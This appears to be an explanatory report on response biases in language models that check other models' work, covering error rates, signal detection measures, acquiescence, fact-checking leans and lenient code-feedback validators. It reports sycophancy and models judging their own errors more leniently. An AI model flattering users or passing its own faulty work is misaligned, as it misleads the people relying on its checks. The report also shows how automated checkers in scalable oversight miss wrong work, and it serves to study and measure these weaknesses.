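# Systematic response biases when language models verify claims made by other models

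## What bias in a checking model is, and how it is measured

Developers now use language models to check the work of other language models. One model writes a program, a proof, a factual answer or a recommendation, and another judges it, often before any person has seen it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an automated reviewer, running on the company's own model, Claude, that reads proposed changes to the codebase before they merge. In this report, a claim is any output that can be right or wrong, and a checker is the model that judges it.

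A checker can pass a wrong claim, which is a false acceptance, or flag a correct one, which is a false rejection. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong claims it passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct claims it flags. The two rates have different denominators, so a checker can do very well on one and badly on the other. Anthropic ran its reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a false acceptance rate of about two thirds, though on a hard sample, since strong engineers had already missed every one of those bugs. The figure doesn't measure how much sound code the reviewer would have flagged.

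Checking models make systematic mistakes. Some pass nearly everything, some flag a great deal of correct work, and a verdict can change with the wording of the question or the text around the claim. A checker is biased when it systematically favours one verdict, or one sort of claim, in a way that the correctness of the claims does not justify.

### The same error under opposite names

Researchers borrow terms from medical testing and machine learning, but they disagree about which outcome to call "positive". Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, count a correct claim as positive, so their true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct claims accepted and their true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong claims caught. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which plants out-of-date clauses for a reviewer to find, counts a finding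 as positive. A "false positive" in that paper is a correct answer that the reviewer flagged, whereas for Lee and colleagues it would be a wrong answer that was accepted.

| What happens | Name | If "correct" is positive | If "wrong" is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong claim passes | False acceptance | False positive, false alarm; rate = FPR = 1 − TNR | False negative, miss; rate = 1 − TPR |
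| The checker flags a correct claim | False rejection | False negative, miss; rate = 1 − TPR | False positive, false alarm; rate = FPR = 1 − TNR |

"False alarm" has opposite meanings in different papers. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) uses it for a correct solution that the checker flags. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a wrong answer that the checker accepts. The glossary of *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses the unambiguous terms "false-accept rate" and "false-reject rate".

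### Sensitivity and criterion

Two error rates are enough to describe a checker, but each depends on both how well the checker tells wrong claims from correct ones and how readily it flags claims. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. Psychologists developed it to study perceptual decisions under uncertainty, and several groups have since applied it to language models.

The theory treats each claim as giving the checker some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Wrong claims give more of it on average, but the two distributions overlap. The checker flags a claim whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Let H be the share of wrong claims it flags (one minus the false acceptance rate) and FA the share of correct claims it flags (the false rejection rate). Then

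d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a share into a number of standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two distributions, and at zero the checker flags wrong and correct claims equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Negative c means quick to reject and positive c means quick to accept. (Cai and colleagues count acceptance as the signal, which leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c. Lee and colleagues use "sensitivity" for something else again, the share of correct claims accepted.)

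In a hypothetical example, checker A flags 90% of wrong claims and 40% of correct ones, while checker B flags 60% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 10% | 40% |
| False rejection rate | 40% | 10% |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| c | −0.51 | +0.51 |
| Accuracy, half the claims wrong | 75% | 75% |

For A, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.4) is −0.25, so the difference is about 1.53 and minus half the sum is about −0.51. For B, the difference is the same and minus half the sum is about 0.51. A and B have the same ability and the same accuracy on an even mix of correct and wrong claims, but A wrongly flags four times as many correct claims as B, and B passes four times as many wrong claims as A.

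*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looks at a test of whether a model should call a tool before answering. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had similar balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on each kind of example) of 0.65 and 0.64, but opposite biases. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

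A checker's bias can also change while its accuracy stays nearly the same. Cai and colleagues asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation attached to the answer. With explanations, false acceptances rose by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, but false rejections fell by nearly as much, so average accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

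Reporting only one error rate is no better. Mazaheri and Mazaheri argue that a drop in false rejections may mean that a checker has become better at telling correct work from wrong work, or only that it flags less. They therefore run every condition on two sets of worked mathematics solutions, 929 known to be correct and 929 known to contain an error. Neither d′ nor c can be calculated from a test set that contains only correct work or only wrong work.

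The formulas assume that the evidence has the same spread for wrong and correct claims. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on three small models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families, using the probability a model gave its own answer as the evidence, and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. With unequal spreads, moving the threshold alone also changes the simple d′ somewhat, so small differences in d′ between conditions deserve some suspicion. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% make z infinite, so researchers usually add a fraction of a case to each count before computing the rates.

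### Base rates and the cost of a flag

The base rate is the share of claims that are wrong before checking. If 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, the base rate is 5%. It doesn't affect either of the checker's error rates, but it affects nearly everything a user of the checker notices.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 45 | 30 |
| Wrong claims passed | 5 | 20 |
| Correct claims flagged | 380 | 95 |
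| All flags | 425 | 125 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 61.5% | 88.5% |

The two checkers that tied at 75% accuracy now differ by 27 points, though neither has changed. B scores higher because most claims are correct and B seldom flags a correct claim. A checker that passed every claim without reading it would score 95%, higher than either.

The choice between A and B depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A catches 15 more errors than B but raises 285 more false flags, so at this base rate A is better only if a missed error does more than 19 times as much harm as a false flag. If half the claims were wrong, A would be better whenever a missed error did more harm than a false flag.

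A threshold away from zero can thus be a sensible choice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* how OpenAI made that choice for its automated code reviewer, which by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. They multiply the chance that a comment is right by the loss it would prevent, then weigh the result against the effort of checking the comment and the damage from a false alarm. They accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer spurious comments, reasoning that programmers ignore a noisy reviewer. For checks that supply the reward during training, they prefer the opposite and tolerate more false alarms. A threshold is a bias when nobody chose it, or when it shifts with something that has no bearing on whether the claim is correct.

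The base rate also distorts scores. Many evaluations report the share of a model's answers that a checker passes and treat this as the model's accuracy. If θ is the true accuracy, the expected pass rate is

θ × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − θ) × false acceptance rate.

Checker A scores a model that is right half the time at 35%, and Checker B scores it at 65%. Lee and colleagues show that the direction of the error depends on the model's true accuracy, θ. Their example checker, with 30% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, overstates any true accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. The error changes direction at 20% for A and at 80% for B. Two models can therefore look closer in accuracy than they are, and a comparison between scores from different checkers may mean very little.

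If both error rates are known, the distortion can be removed by subtracting the false acceptance rate from the pass rate, then dividing by one minus the sum of the two error rates. That divisor, which statisticians call the Youden index, is 0.5 for both A and B, and the corrected score is 50% in each case. In one setting that Lee and colleagues work through, about 200 examples with human labels are enough to estimate the corrected score with an interval 0.1 wide. The correction works only if the error rates measured on the labelled examples also apply to the claims being checked, and it corrects the average without identifying which claims were wrong.

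### Judging one claim and choosing between two

So far the checker has passed or flagged one claim at a time. In the other common set-up, it sees two answers and judges which is better. In their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) call these pointwise and pairwise evaluation, and warn against substituting one for the other. A model may score one answer 5 and another 4, then prefer the one it scored 4 when it sees them together. It may also prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z.

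The two formats are open to different biases. A checker that is quick to accept will favour both answers in a pair, so in theory this bias cancels out. In the textbook model, Checkers A and B would each pick the correct claim from a pair of one correct and one wrong about 86% of the time, so this test could not distinguish them. Differences other than quality can bias the choice between two answers, such as their position in the prompt (position bias), their length (length bias) or the model that wrote them. The checker has to pick an answer even when both are wrong, so false acceptance and false rejection do not apply in the usual sense. Researchers instead swap the order of the answers and count how often the verdict changes.

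The distortion described above also affects pairwise scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies the pass-rate formula to win rates by replacing θ with the share of pairs in which people prefer a given model. If a judge picks the wrong side in 20% of pairs, a model that people prefer 80% of the time wins only 68% of the time.

### Why scalable oversight leans on checkers

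*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. An older definition, from Amodei and colleagues (2016), is about training a model well with limited human attention. Both definitions lead to using AI to help with supervision. In debate, models argue for and against an answer in front of a human judge. In critique methods, a model called a critic writes out the faults it finds, for a person or another model to weigh. Even crude help can work. In the 2022 experiment, people chatting with an unreliable assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points on two question-answering tests, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points.

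The volume of AI-generated work is another reason to use automated checkers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before the content becomes too difficult for them. They also find no documented case of a frontier lab using formal protocols such as debate in production. However, OpenAI and Anthropic use automated reviewers daily, and bias in such a checker affects what people review. They may never look at the claims it passes, but the ones it flags return to them, and Checker A flags 425 of every 1,000 claims.

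### Bias, inability and sycophancy

A high error rate alone is not evidence of bias. If a checker passes 90% of wrong claims and 90% of correct ones, its d′ is zero, and changing its threshold won't make it useful. If it passes 90% of wrong claims but 99.9% of correct ones, its d′ is about 1.8, higher than A's or B's, and it only needs to flag more claims. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which measured d′ and c in models that audit recommendations, concludes that poor sensitivity calls for a more capable model, while a misplaced criterion calls for recalibration.

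Greater ability seems to reduce some biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that the more accurate ones changed their verdict less often when the two answers swapped places. The small Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict 32% of the time, while releases of the larger MiniMax did so 12% to 15% of the time. The correlation was very strong (−0.957), but it comes from one dataset, and even the best judges still showed some bias. The criterion looks less tied to size. Dong and colleagues found that sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family, but two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, had criteria on opposite sides of neutral. They also shifted a model's criterion by altering its internal activations, without significantly changing its sensitivity, which suggests that a lean is not just a lack of ability.

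Sycophancy is a separate bias, usually defined as a tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This definition comes from Sharma and colleagues and is restated in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026). *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) formally requires a cue from the user that invites agreement, a response that moves towards the cue, and a resulting loss of independent judgement. A checker that passes a wrong proof after the user has called it brilliant may therefore be sycophantic, but if it passes the same proof without any such cue, it has some other problem.

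Sycophancy is also easy to confuse with ignorance. To separate them, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) tests only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) asks each question without pressure and then with it, and separates models that abandon a correct answer from those that had no reliable answer to abandon. The same comparison works for checkers, since any bias that remains when the user's opinion is removed from the prompt is not sycophancy. It may be acquiescence, which *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), following survey research on people, defines as the tendency to endorse any assertion in a question, regardless of its content. The question "Is this correct?" can trigger acquiescence even when the prompt includes no user opinion.

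## Whether models lean towards yes or no in questions and fact-checks

Survey researchers have for decades studied acquiescence, people's tendency to say yes. For example, more people call the weather good when asked "Is the weather good?" than when asked whether it is "good or bad". In a 1999 review of survey research, Jon Krosnick put the effect at about 10%. Language models learn from human writing, so they might share this tendency.

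Tjuatja and colleagues ran the first direct test in 2024, on models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3 generation. They rewrote 176 questions with phrases such as "wouldn't you say" and found no consistent pattern. The phrases may have made the result harder to interpret, because it isn't always clear what "yes" means in reply to a negative question.

### Five wordings of the same question

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Daniel Braun of Marburg University repeated the test on a larger scale and with plainer wording. He took 7,595 two-way questions from nine tasks on legal texts, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some call for legal judgement, such as whether a clause in a consumer contract is void. Others only call for careful reading, such as whether a sentence defines a term. He put each question to five models in five ways:

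- neutral: what kind of clause is this, "Valid" or "Void"?
- yes/no: is this clause valid?
- agreement: do you agree that this clause is valid?
- negated agreement: don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- disagreement: do you disagree that this clause is valid?

The first of the two neutral options is A and the second is B. A "yes" means A in the yes/no and agreement questions, but B in the disagreement question.

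In English, rewording the question pushed the models towards "no", the opposite of the effect in people. Compared with the neutral question, the yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to B by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Asking "do you agree" raised it by 29% to 187%, and "don't you agree" by 21% to 148%. On the disagreement question, four of the five models answered "no" more often than they had chosen B on the neutral one. "No" signals agreement there, so Braun concludes that the models favour the word itself, whatever it implies. In German and Polish, the wording also changed the answers, but in no consistent direction. The yes/no form changed the number of "no" answers by −24% to +220% in German and by −29% to +536% in Polish.

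The last step of the English argument has a weak point. On the disagreement question "no" stands for A, so the natural comparison is with how often the model chose A, not B. The English counts, turned into percentages, look like this:

| Model | Chose A (neutral) | "Yes, it is A" | "Yes, I agree it is A" | "Yes, I disagree that it is A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 59% |
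| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 57% |

A consistent model can't both agree and disagree with the same statement, so the last two columns should add up to 100%. They add up to 98% for GPT-4o and to between 120% and 130% for the other four models, which means those four answered "yes" to both questions at least a fifth of the time. That looks more like human acquiescence than a preference for "no". The Polish sums all exceed 100%, with one reaching 162%, while the German sums range from 85% to 134%. This evidence for acquiescence isn't conclusive, because "Do you disagree that…" is an awkward question and some of the answers may reflect confusion, though confusion alone is unlikely to bring Llama 3.3 70B to 92%.

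The neutral question is also a doubtful baseline, because option A always came first and three models chose A at least 80% of the time. In the two largest English tasks, which make up three quarters of the English questions, only about half of the statements are true, so some of the apparent move towards "no" was a correction. One of those two tasks asks whether a contract clause caps liability. Under the neutral wording, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 99% of the wrong statements and rejected none of the correct ones. Under the yes/no wording, it accepted 7% of the wrong statements and rejected 34% of the correct ones, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 80%. It did better still with "Do you agree", accepting 15% of the wrong statements and rejecting 12% of the correct ones.

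If half of the statements are true, a model without a lean should answer "yes" about half the time. By that standard, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B answered "yes" too often to the plain yes/no question, and the other three too rarely. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that these models give contradictory answers when the wording changes, but much weaker evidence that they share a lean towards "no".

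### Questions where "yes" and "no" are right equally often

A test that controls which answer is right can measure a lean towards yes or no more directly. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) uses 14,320 prompts about what follows from words like "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if Savir must be at the party, it follows that he probably is, but this doesn't follow if he only might be there. Each inference appears in an affirmative form ("Is it true that…?"), where "yes" is correct if the inference is valid, and a negated form ("Is it false that…?"), where "yes" is correct if it is invalid.

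A model's lean is its accuracy when "yes" is right minus its accuracy when "no" is right. A model that always answers "yes" gets +1, and one that always answers "no" gets −1. Across 29 models, the lean ranged from +0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B to −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B, with 15 models leaning towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". It also varies within a family. From the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, the values are +0.84, +0.53, −0.57, +0.28, −0.39 and −0.17.

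Overall accuracy hides a model's lean towards "yes" or "no". Qwen3-0.6B answers 54.8% of all the prompts correctly, slightly better than chance, but it is right 94% of the time when the correct answer is "yes" and 9.5% of the time when it is "no". Hasan and colleagues therefore score each model by the lower of these two accuracies, which they call the competence floor. A model that gives the same answer to everything scores 0, a coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect reasoner scores 1, whatever share of the questions have "yes" as their answer. The score equals the average of the two accuracies minus half the gap between them, so it penalises a model for leaning towards either answer.

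Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5. The best was Gemma 4 31B at 0.675, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.642, while Claude Opus 4.7 got 0.570. The score doesn't separate a lean from a lack of ability. GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B have nearly the same score (0.455 and 0.469), but GPT-5.4-mini leans clearly towards "no", whereas Llama has almost no lean and is close to chance on everything. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, and the same models might lean less with it on.

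The affirmative questions resemble an ordinary check, and their results convert into the error rates and signal detection measures defined earlier:

| Model | False acceptance | False rejection | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 0.6% | 2.9 | +1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 11% | 2.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11% | 33% | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.7% | 55% | 2.3 | −1.3 |
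| Qwen3-0.6B | 97% | 0.3% | 0.9 | +2.3 |

These figures are rough because they pool inferences of unequal difficulty and some of the rates are close to zero. Still, the small Gemma 4 E2B separates valid from invalid inferences about as well as Opus 4.7 does, but it rejects more than half of the valid ones. Sonnet accepts nearly three times as many invalid inferences as Opus, although both come from the same developer.

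Five affirmative phrasings, from "Is it true that…?" to "Does it follow that…?", produced average accuracies within four points of each other. Replacing "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid" had a much larger effect, raising the share of "yes" answers from 23.5% to 84.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 10% to 66% for Opus 4.7. Hasan and colleagues score most of the extra "yes" answers as mistakes, and average accuracy fell from 52.3% to 33.6%. They point out that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement. I wouldn't call these answers a failure of logic, since many people would respond the same way.

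### A true and a false version of every statement

A checker usually has a text to check against, and the first systematic evidence of a lean in that setting came from models that are now old. *Large Language Models are Skeptics* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2024) took 2,290 yes/no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, each with a background passage, and turned each question into two statements, one giving the right answer ("The answer to the question … is 'Yes'") and one giving the wrong answer. The "All-True" prompt contains only right statements, so every "False" is a false rejection, and the "All-False" prompt contains only wrong ones, so every "True" is a false acceptance. Both statements depend on the same knowledge, so a model without a lean should do about equally well on them.

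| Model | False rejection (All-True) | False acceptance (All-False) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 27% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, June 2023) | 47% | 22% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26% | 18% | 1.6 | −0.1 |

All three models rejected correct statements more often than they accepted wrong ones, though the difference was small for GPT-4. The tendency was weaker on BoolQ, an easier set of questions.

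Song and colleagues then had each model rewrite the passage and the statement in its own words before judging. This helped ChatGPT, whose false rejections fell from 47% to 38% while its false acceptances barely changed. GPT-4's threshold, however, moved sharply towards rejection. Its false rejections rose from 26% to 45% and its false acceptances fell from 18% to 10%, while d′ changed little, from 1.6 to 1.4.

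One of their examples suggests a partial explanation. The passage describes the chemistry of quartz, and the question is whether quartz would be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen. ChatGPT answered "False" both to the statement that the answer is "Yes" and to the statement that it is "No". These replies contradict each other, but the passage doesn't settle the question, and the prompt called for an answer of true or false according to the passage. ChatGPT may have chosen "False" as the closest available option to "not supported".

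### When "Not Enough Evidence" is an option

Many fact-checking systems allow verdicts other than true or false. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied HerO, a pipeline of open models that served as the baseline for that year's FEVER workshop on automated fact-checking. The pipeline has a model write imaginary fact-checking passages about a claim, searches a document store for similar text, turns the results into questions and answers, and picks one of four verdicts: "Supported", "Refuted", "Not Enough Evidence" or "Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking". Bakke and Heggelund used Llama 3.1 8B throughout.

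Bakke and Heggelund first gave the model 500 real-world claims without any documents. It answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 235 of them (47%), refuted 133 and supported 99. With the full pipeline, which retrieves evidence, "Not Enough Evidence" fell to 12, "Refuted" rose to 334 and "Supported" rose to 142. Only 8 of the 235 undecided claims stayed undecided. The model's caution was therefore mostly a reasonable response to having no evidence. However, they cite a 2023 study by Hoes and colleagues in which ChatGPT 3.5, also working from memory, declined to give a verdict on only 1% to 8% of claims.

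The counts don't show whether refuting two thirds of the claims was excessive. Professional fact-checkers tend to pick dubious claims, so most of the refutations may have been right.

Bakke and Heggelund also tried to shift the verdicts by telling the model to write its imaginary passages in support of the claim, against it, or in a balanced way. Around half of the retrieved documents changed, but the verdicts hardly did. The supporting version moved 4% of claims from "Refuted" to "Supported", and no other version moved any category by more than 0.8 points. The model also refused to write at least one supporting passage for 94 of the 500 claims, compared with 2 when asked for opposing passages. So this pipeline leans against claims at the search stage, but most of that lean disappears before the verdict.

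Whether an undecided claim counts as a false acceptance or a false rejection depends on how someone chooses to treat it. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, provide data that show how much this choice matters. They had GPT-4o write news stories from prompts with deliberate errors, such as a wrong date for a tennis final, and extracted 697 separate claims by hand, of which 532 were false and 165 true. GPT-4o then judged the claims, first from memory and then with Google search results.

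| GPT-4o's verdicts | From memory | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| False claims it called true | 5.5% | 13% |
| True claims it called false | 2.4% | 15% |
| False claims left undecided | 56% | 16% |
| True claims left undecided | 11% | 18% |
| False acceptance rate if undecided claims pass | 61% | 28% |
| False rejection rate if undecided claims count as flagged | 13% | 32% |

Search results cut false acceptances by more than half when undecided claims were counted as accepted. When undecided claims were counted as flagged, search results raised false acceptances from 5.5% to 13% and false rejections from 13% to 32%.

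Search results also changed the lean. Among the claims it decided from memory, GPT-4o leaned towards acceptance, accepting 12% of the false claims and rejecting 3% of the true ones. With search results, the figures were 15% and 18%. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts in the search condition to irrelevant results. They also found that GPT-4o often gave a verdict when the search had returned nothing. An empty list of results may have worked as a hint that the claim was false. Three quarters of the claims were false, which would have made this hint seem more reliable than it was.

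### A judge that misses unsupported statements

Other checkers lean towards acceptance even when given the full source. Vectara, a company that ranks language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported statements, needs an automated judge to count them. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, built one, FaithJudge, on OpenAI's o3-mini. Before judging a summary, FaithJudge is given other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the unsupported parts.

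FaithJudge passed 74 of the 396 summaries that annotators had found unfaithful (a false acceptance rate of 19%) and flagged 27 of the 203 sound ones (a false rejection rate of 13%). In total it flagged 349 summaries when 396 were unfaithful, which fits Tamber and colleagues' statement that it tends to under-report hallucinations. Its threshold explains only part of this shortfall. With a d′ of 2.0 and a c of about +0.1, it leans only slightly towards passing summaries. A judge with the same d′ and a neutral threshold would still have flagged only about 365, because two thirds of the summaries were unfaithful and so there were more chances to miss one than to raise a false alarm. FaithJudge could easily over-report on a set where most summaries are sound.

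FaithJudge flagged more summaries as unfaithful when it was shown more annotated examples, including noticeably more of the unfaithful ones and slightly more of the faithful ones.

### How much of the lean comes from faulty labels

All of these error rates are accurate only if the dataset's labels are correct. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are in *Verifying the Verifiers*, using 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each statement comes with a document and is labelled according to whether the document supports it. Four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, judged every statement. When a model's judgement differed from the label and three automated judges found no fault in its reasoning, two people examined the case.

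That left 344 statements. The label was wrong for 117 of them, 159 were open to argument, and 68 were plain mistakes by the model. So when one of these models disagreed with a benchmark and gave a coherent reason, it was clearly wrong about one time in five.

The label errors were also lopsided. The collection began with almost equal numbers of supported and unsupported statements, but after corrections and the removal of ambiguous cases it had 897 supported and 693 unsupported ones. These totals imply that roughly 70 or more of the 117 corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". Measured against the original labels, a perfect checker would therefore have appeared to accept about 8% of unsupported claims, if not more. Label errors alone could explain an apparent lean of that size towards acceptance.

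The method is somewhat circular, though, because it could only find a faulty label where a model disagreed with that label. If the models lean towards acceptance, they will mostly expose labels that are too strict and miss those that are too lenient. The annotators also read the model's reasoning before they decided, which may have swayed them. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their error rate to the full benchmarks, since they had filtered and rebalanced the statements first.

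A lean towards yes or no should show most clearly in the ambiguous statements, where the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's o1, which had no part in selecting these statements, called 81% to 87% of them supported in the three largest categories of ambiguity. The share fell to between 53% and 60% when the prompt included nine worked examples, only three of which were supported statements. As with FaithJudge, examples made the checker stricter. Neither range is the correct one, because people couldn't agree on the answers.

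Faulty labels can't explain all of the lean towards yes or no. If a label is wrong in the paired test by Song and colleagues, the statement marked true is actually false, and vice versa. The mistake therefore adds an error for both kinds of statement and can't produce a gap between them. The contradictory replies to "do you agree" and "do you disagree" don't depend on labels.

### Language, and what decides the direction

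The language of the claim can matter as much as the model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave two small models 190 claims in each of four languages. The claims came with text from professional fact-checks, edited by a model to remove the verdict. Nearly all the English and Romanian claims were false, so accuracy in those two languages mostly reflects how often a model answered "Refuted". Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% in English, 71% in German, 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian. Qwen 2.5 7B's scores varied less, from 64% in German to 34% in Romanian.

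The claims differ from one language to the next, which could account for part of the gap. Machine translation allows a fairer comparison because the claims stay the same, and it shows that language alone made a large difference. When Shah translated the Romanian claims into English, Llama's score rose from 18% to 51%. For the Greek claims, it rose from 25% to 64%. However, the dataset contains no true claims in these languages, so the results can't show whether Llama became more lenient in Romanian or just less able to tell true claims from false ones. An answer other than "Refuted" may also have been an abstention.

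These results don't support a general rule that models lean towards "yes" or towards "no". The direction depends on the model, the wording, the language and the answer options, and changing any one of them can reverse it. Among later cases, some validators approve most of the faulty feedback on programs, while a panel of nine judges over-predicts contradiction. A developer who wants to know which way a particular checker leans can use the paired design and submit each claim along with its opposite, in the exact wording and language the system will use. The checker is too strict if it often rejects both and too lenient if it often accepts both.

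## Validators that approve nearly everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge feedback that other models wrote on students' faulty programs. It calls the judges "validators" and the feedback writers "generators". Such feedback is harder to check than a factual statement, which can usually be compared with a document, because several different comments can be right about the same bug.

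The test used 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. A generator received the assignment, the faulty program and the test cases, and returned a corrected program with comments tied to line numbers. Human experts marked a comment invalid if it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the program, and valid otherwise. They labelled nearly 6,000 comments from six generators, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and found about 92% valid.

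Fourteen models then judged the comments. The newest were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results cover models from mid-2025 or earlier. Each validator had instructions to list the student's mistakes, compare the program with the corrected version and analyse every comment before labelling it.

Most validators accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 validators, and only 2% were caught by every one.

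A validator that accepts exactly 96% of valid comments and catches exactly 25% of invalid ones has a d′ of 1.1 and a c of +1.2, a strong bias toward accepting. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid comments, the most of the 14 models, but it also rejected 16% of the valid ones, the highest false rejection rate. Its d′ is also 1.1, with a c of +0.4, so it rejected comments more readily than the typical validator but was no better at telling good ones from bad. With a d′ of 1.1, even a neutral threshold would give error rates of about 29% on both valid and invalid comments.

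### How approval inflates a score

A developer choosing between generators usually sees only the share of comments that a validator approves. Here is what a validator with the 96% and 25% rates would report:

| Generator | Truly valid | Approved by the validator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.4% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.5% | 93.2% |
| A hypothetical weak generator | 50% | 85.5% |

The nine-point gap between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 shrinks to less than two points, and a generator that is wrong half the time still gets a respectable score. The validator's own accuracy of about 91% on these comments would hide the problem, even though approving every comment unread would be right 92% of the time.

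The overestimates in the study were fairly small because few comments were invalid. The largest error by any single validator was an underestimate. That validator approved 75.2% of the comments by Qwen Coder Plus, when 92.8% were valid.

### Majority vote, minority veto and regression

Jain and colleagues tried three remedies, and judged each by how closely its estimate of the percentage of a generator's comments that were valid matched the human figure. The first was a majority vote, which accepts a comment if at least eight of the 14 validators call it valid. Its largest error across the six generators was 14.8 percentage points, not much better than the 17.6 points of the worst single validator. Missing verdicts caused much of the error. In 9.7% of cases, a validator gave no usable verdict because it misquoted the comment or broke the output format, and comments that fell short of eight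 votes counted as invalid. Repairing most of these cases cut the largest error to 4.8 points. The vote still caught only 19% of the invalid comments, because voting can't remove a bias toward approval that most validators share.

The second remedy, the minority veto, rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 validators object. After the same repairs, its largest error was 2.8 points. It accepted 95.5% of the valid comments but still accepted 69% of the invalid ones.

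The veto's estimates are good mainly because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. In every 100 comments from this dataset, it wrongly rejects about four valid ones and wrongly accepts about five invalid ones. The estimated number of valid comments is therefore almost right, but nearly two thirds of the comments it rejects are valid. The balance also depends on how many comments are invalid. If half of them were, the same veto would accept 82% of them all as valid. Requiring four objections worked best for this dataset, but finding that number required human labels.

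The third remedy is a regression that estimates every validator's error rates along with every generator's valid share. All 14 models wrote feedback and all 14 judged it, which gives 196 approval rates. Each model therefore also judged its own comments, and models tend to be more lenient towards their own errors, as *Verification Mirage* (2026) found with questions about medical images. The pass-rate formula given earlier predicts each pair's approval rate from the generator's valid share and the validator's two error rates. The regression estimates the 42 unknown values (14 valid shares and 28 error rates) that best reproduce the 196 approval rates. A penalty keeps the solution close to the human labels where these exist, with the most weight on how many invalid comments each validator catches.

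The penalty is essential. Without any human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because a high approval rate could equally come from a good generator or a lenient validator. With labels for one generator, the regression matched the best veto, and with labels for five, the error fell to 1.2 points.

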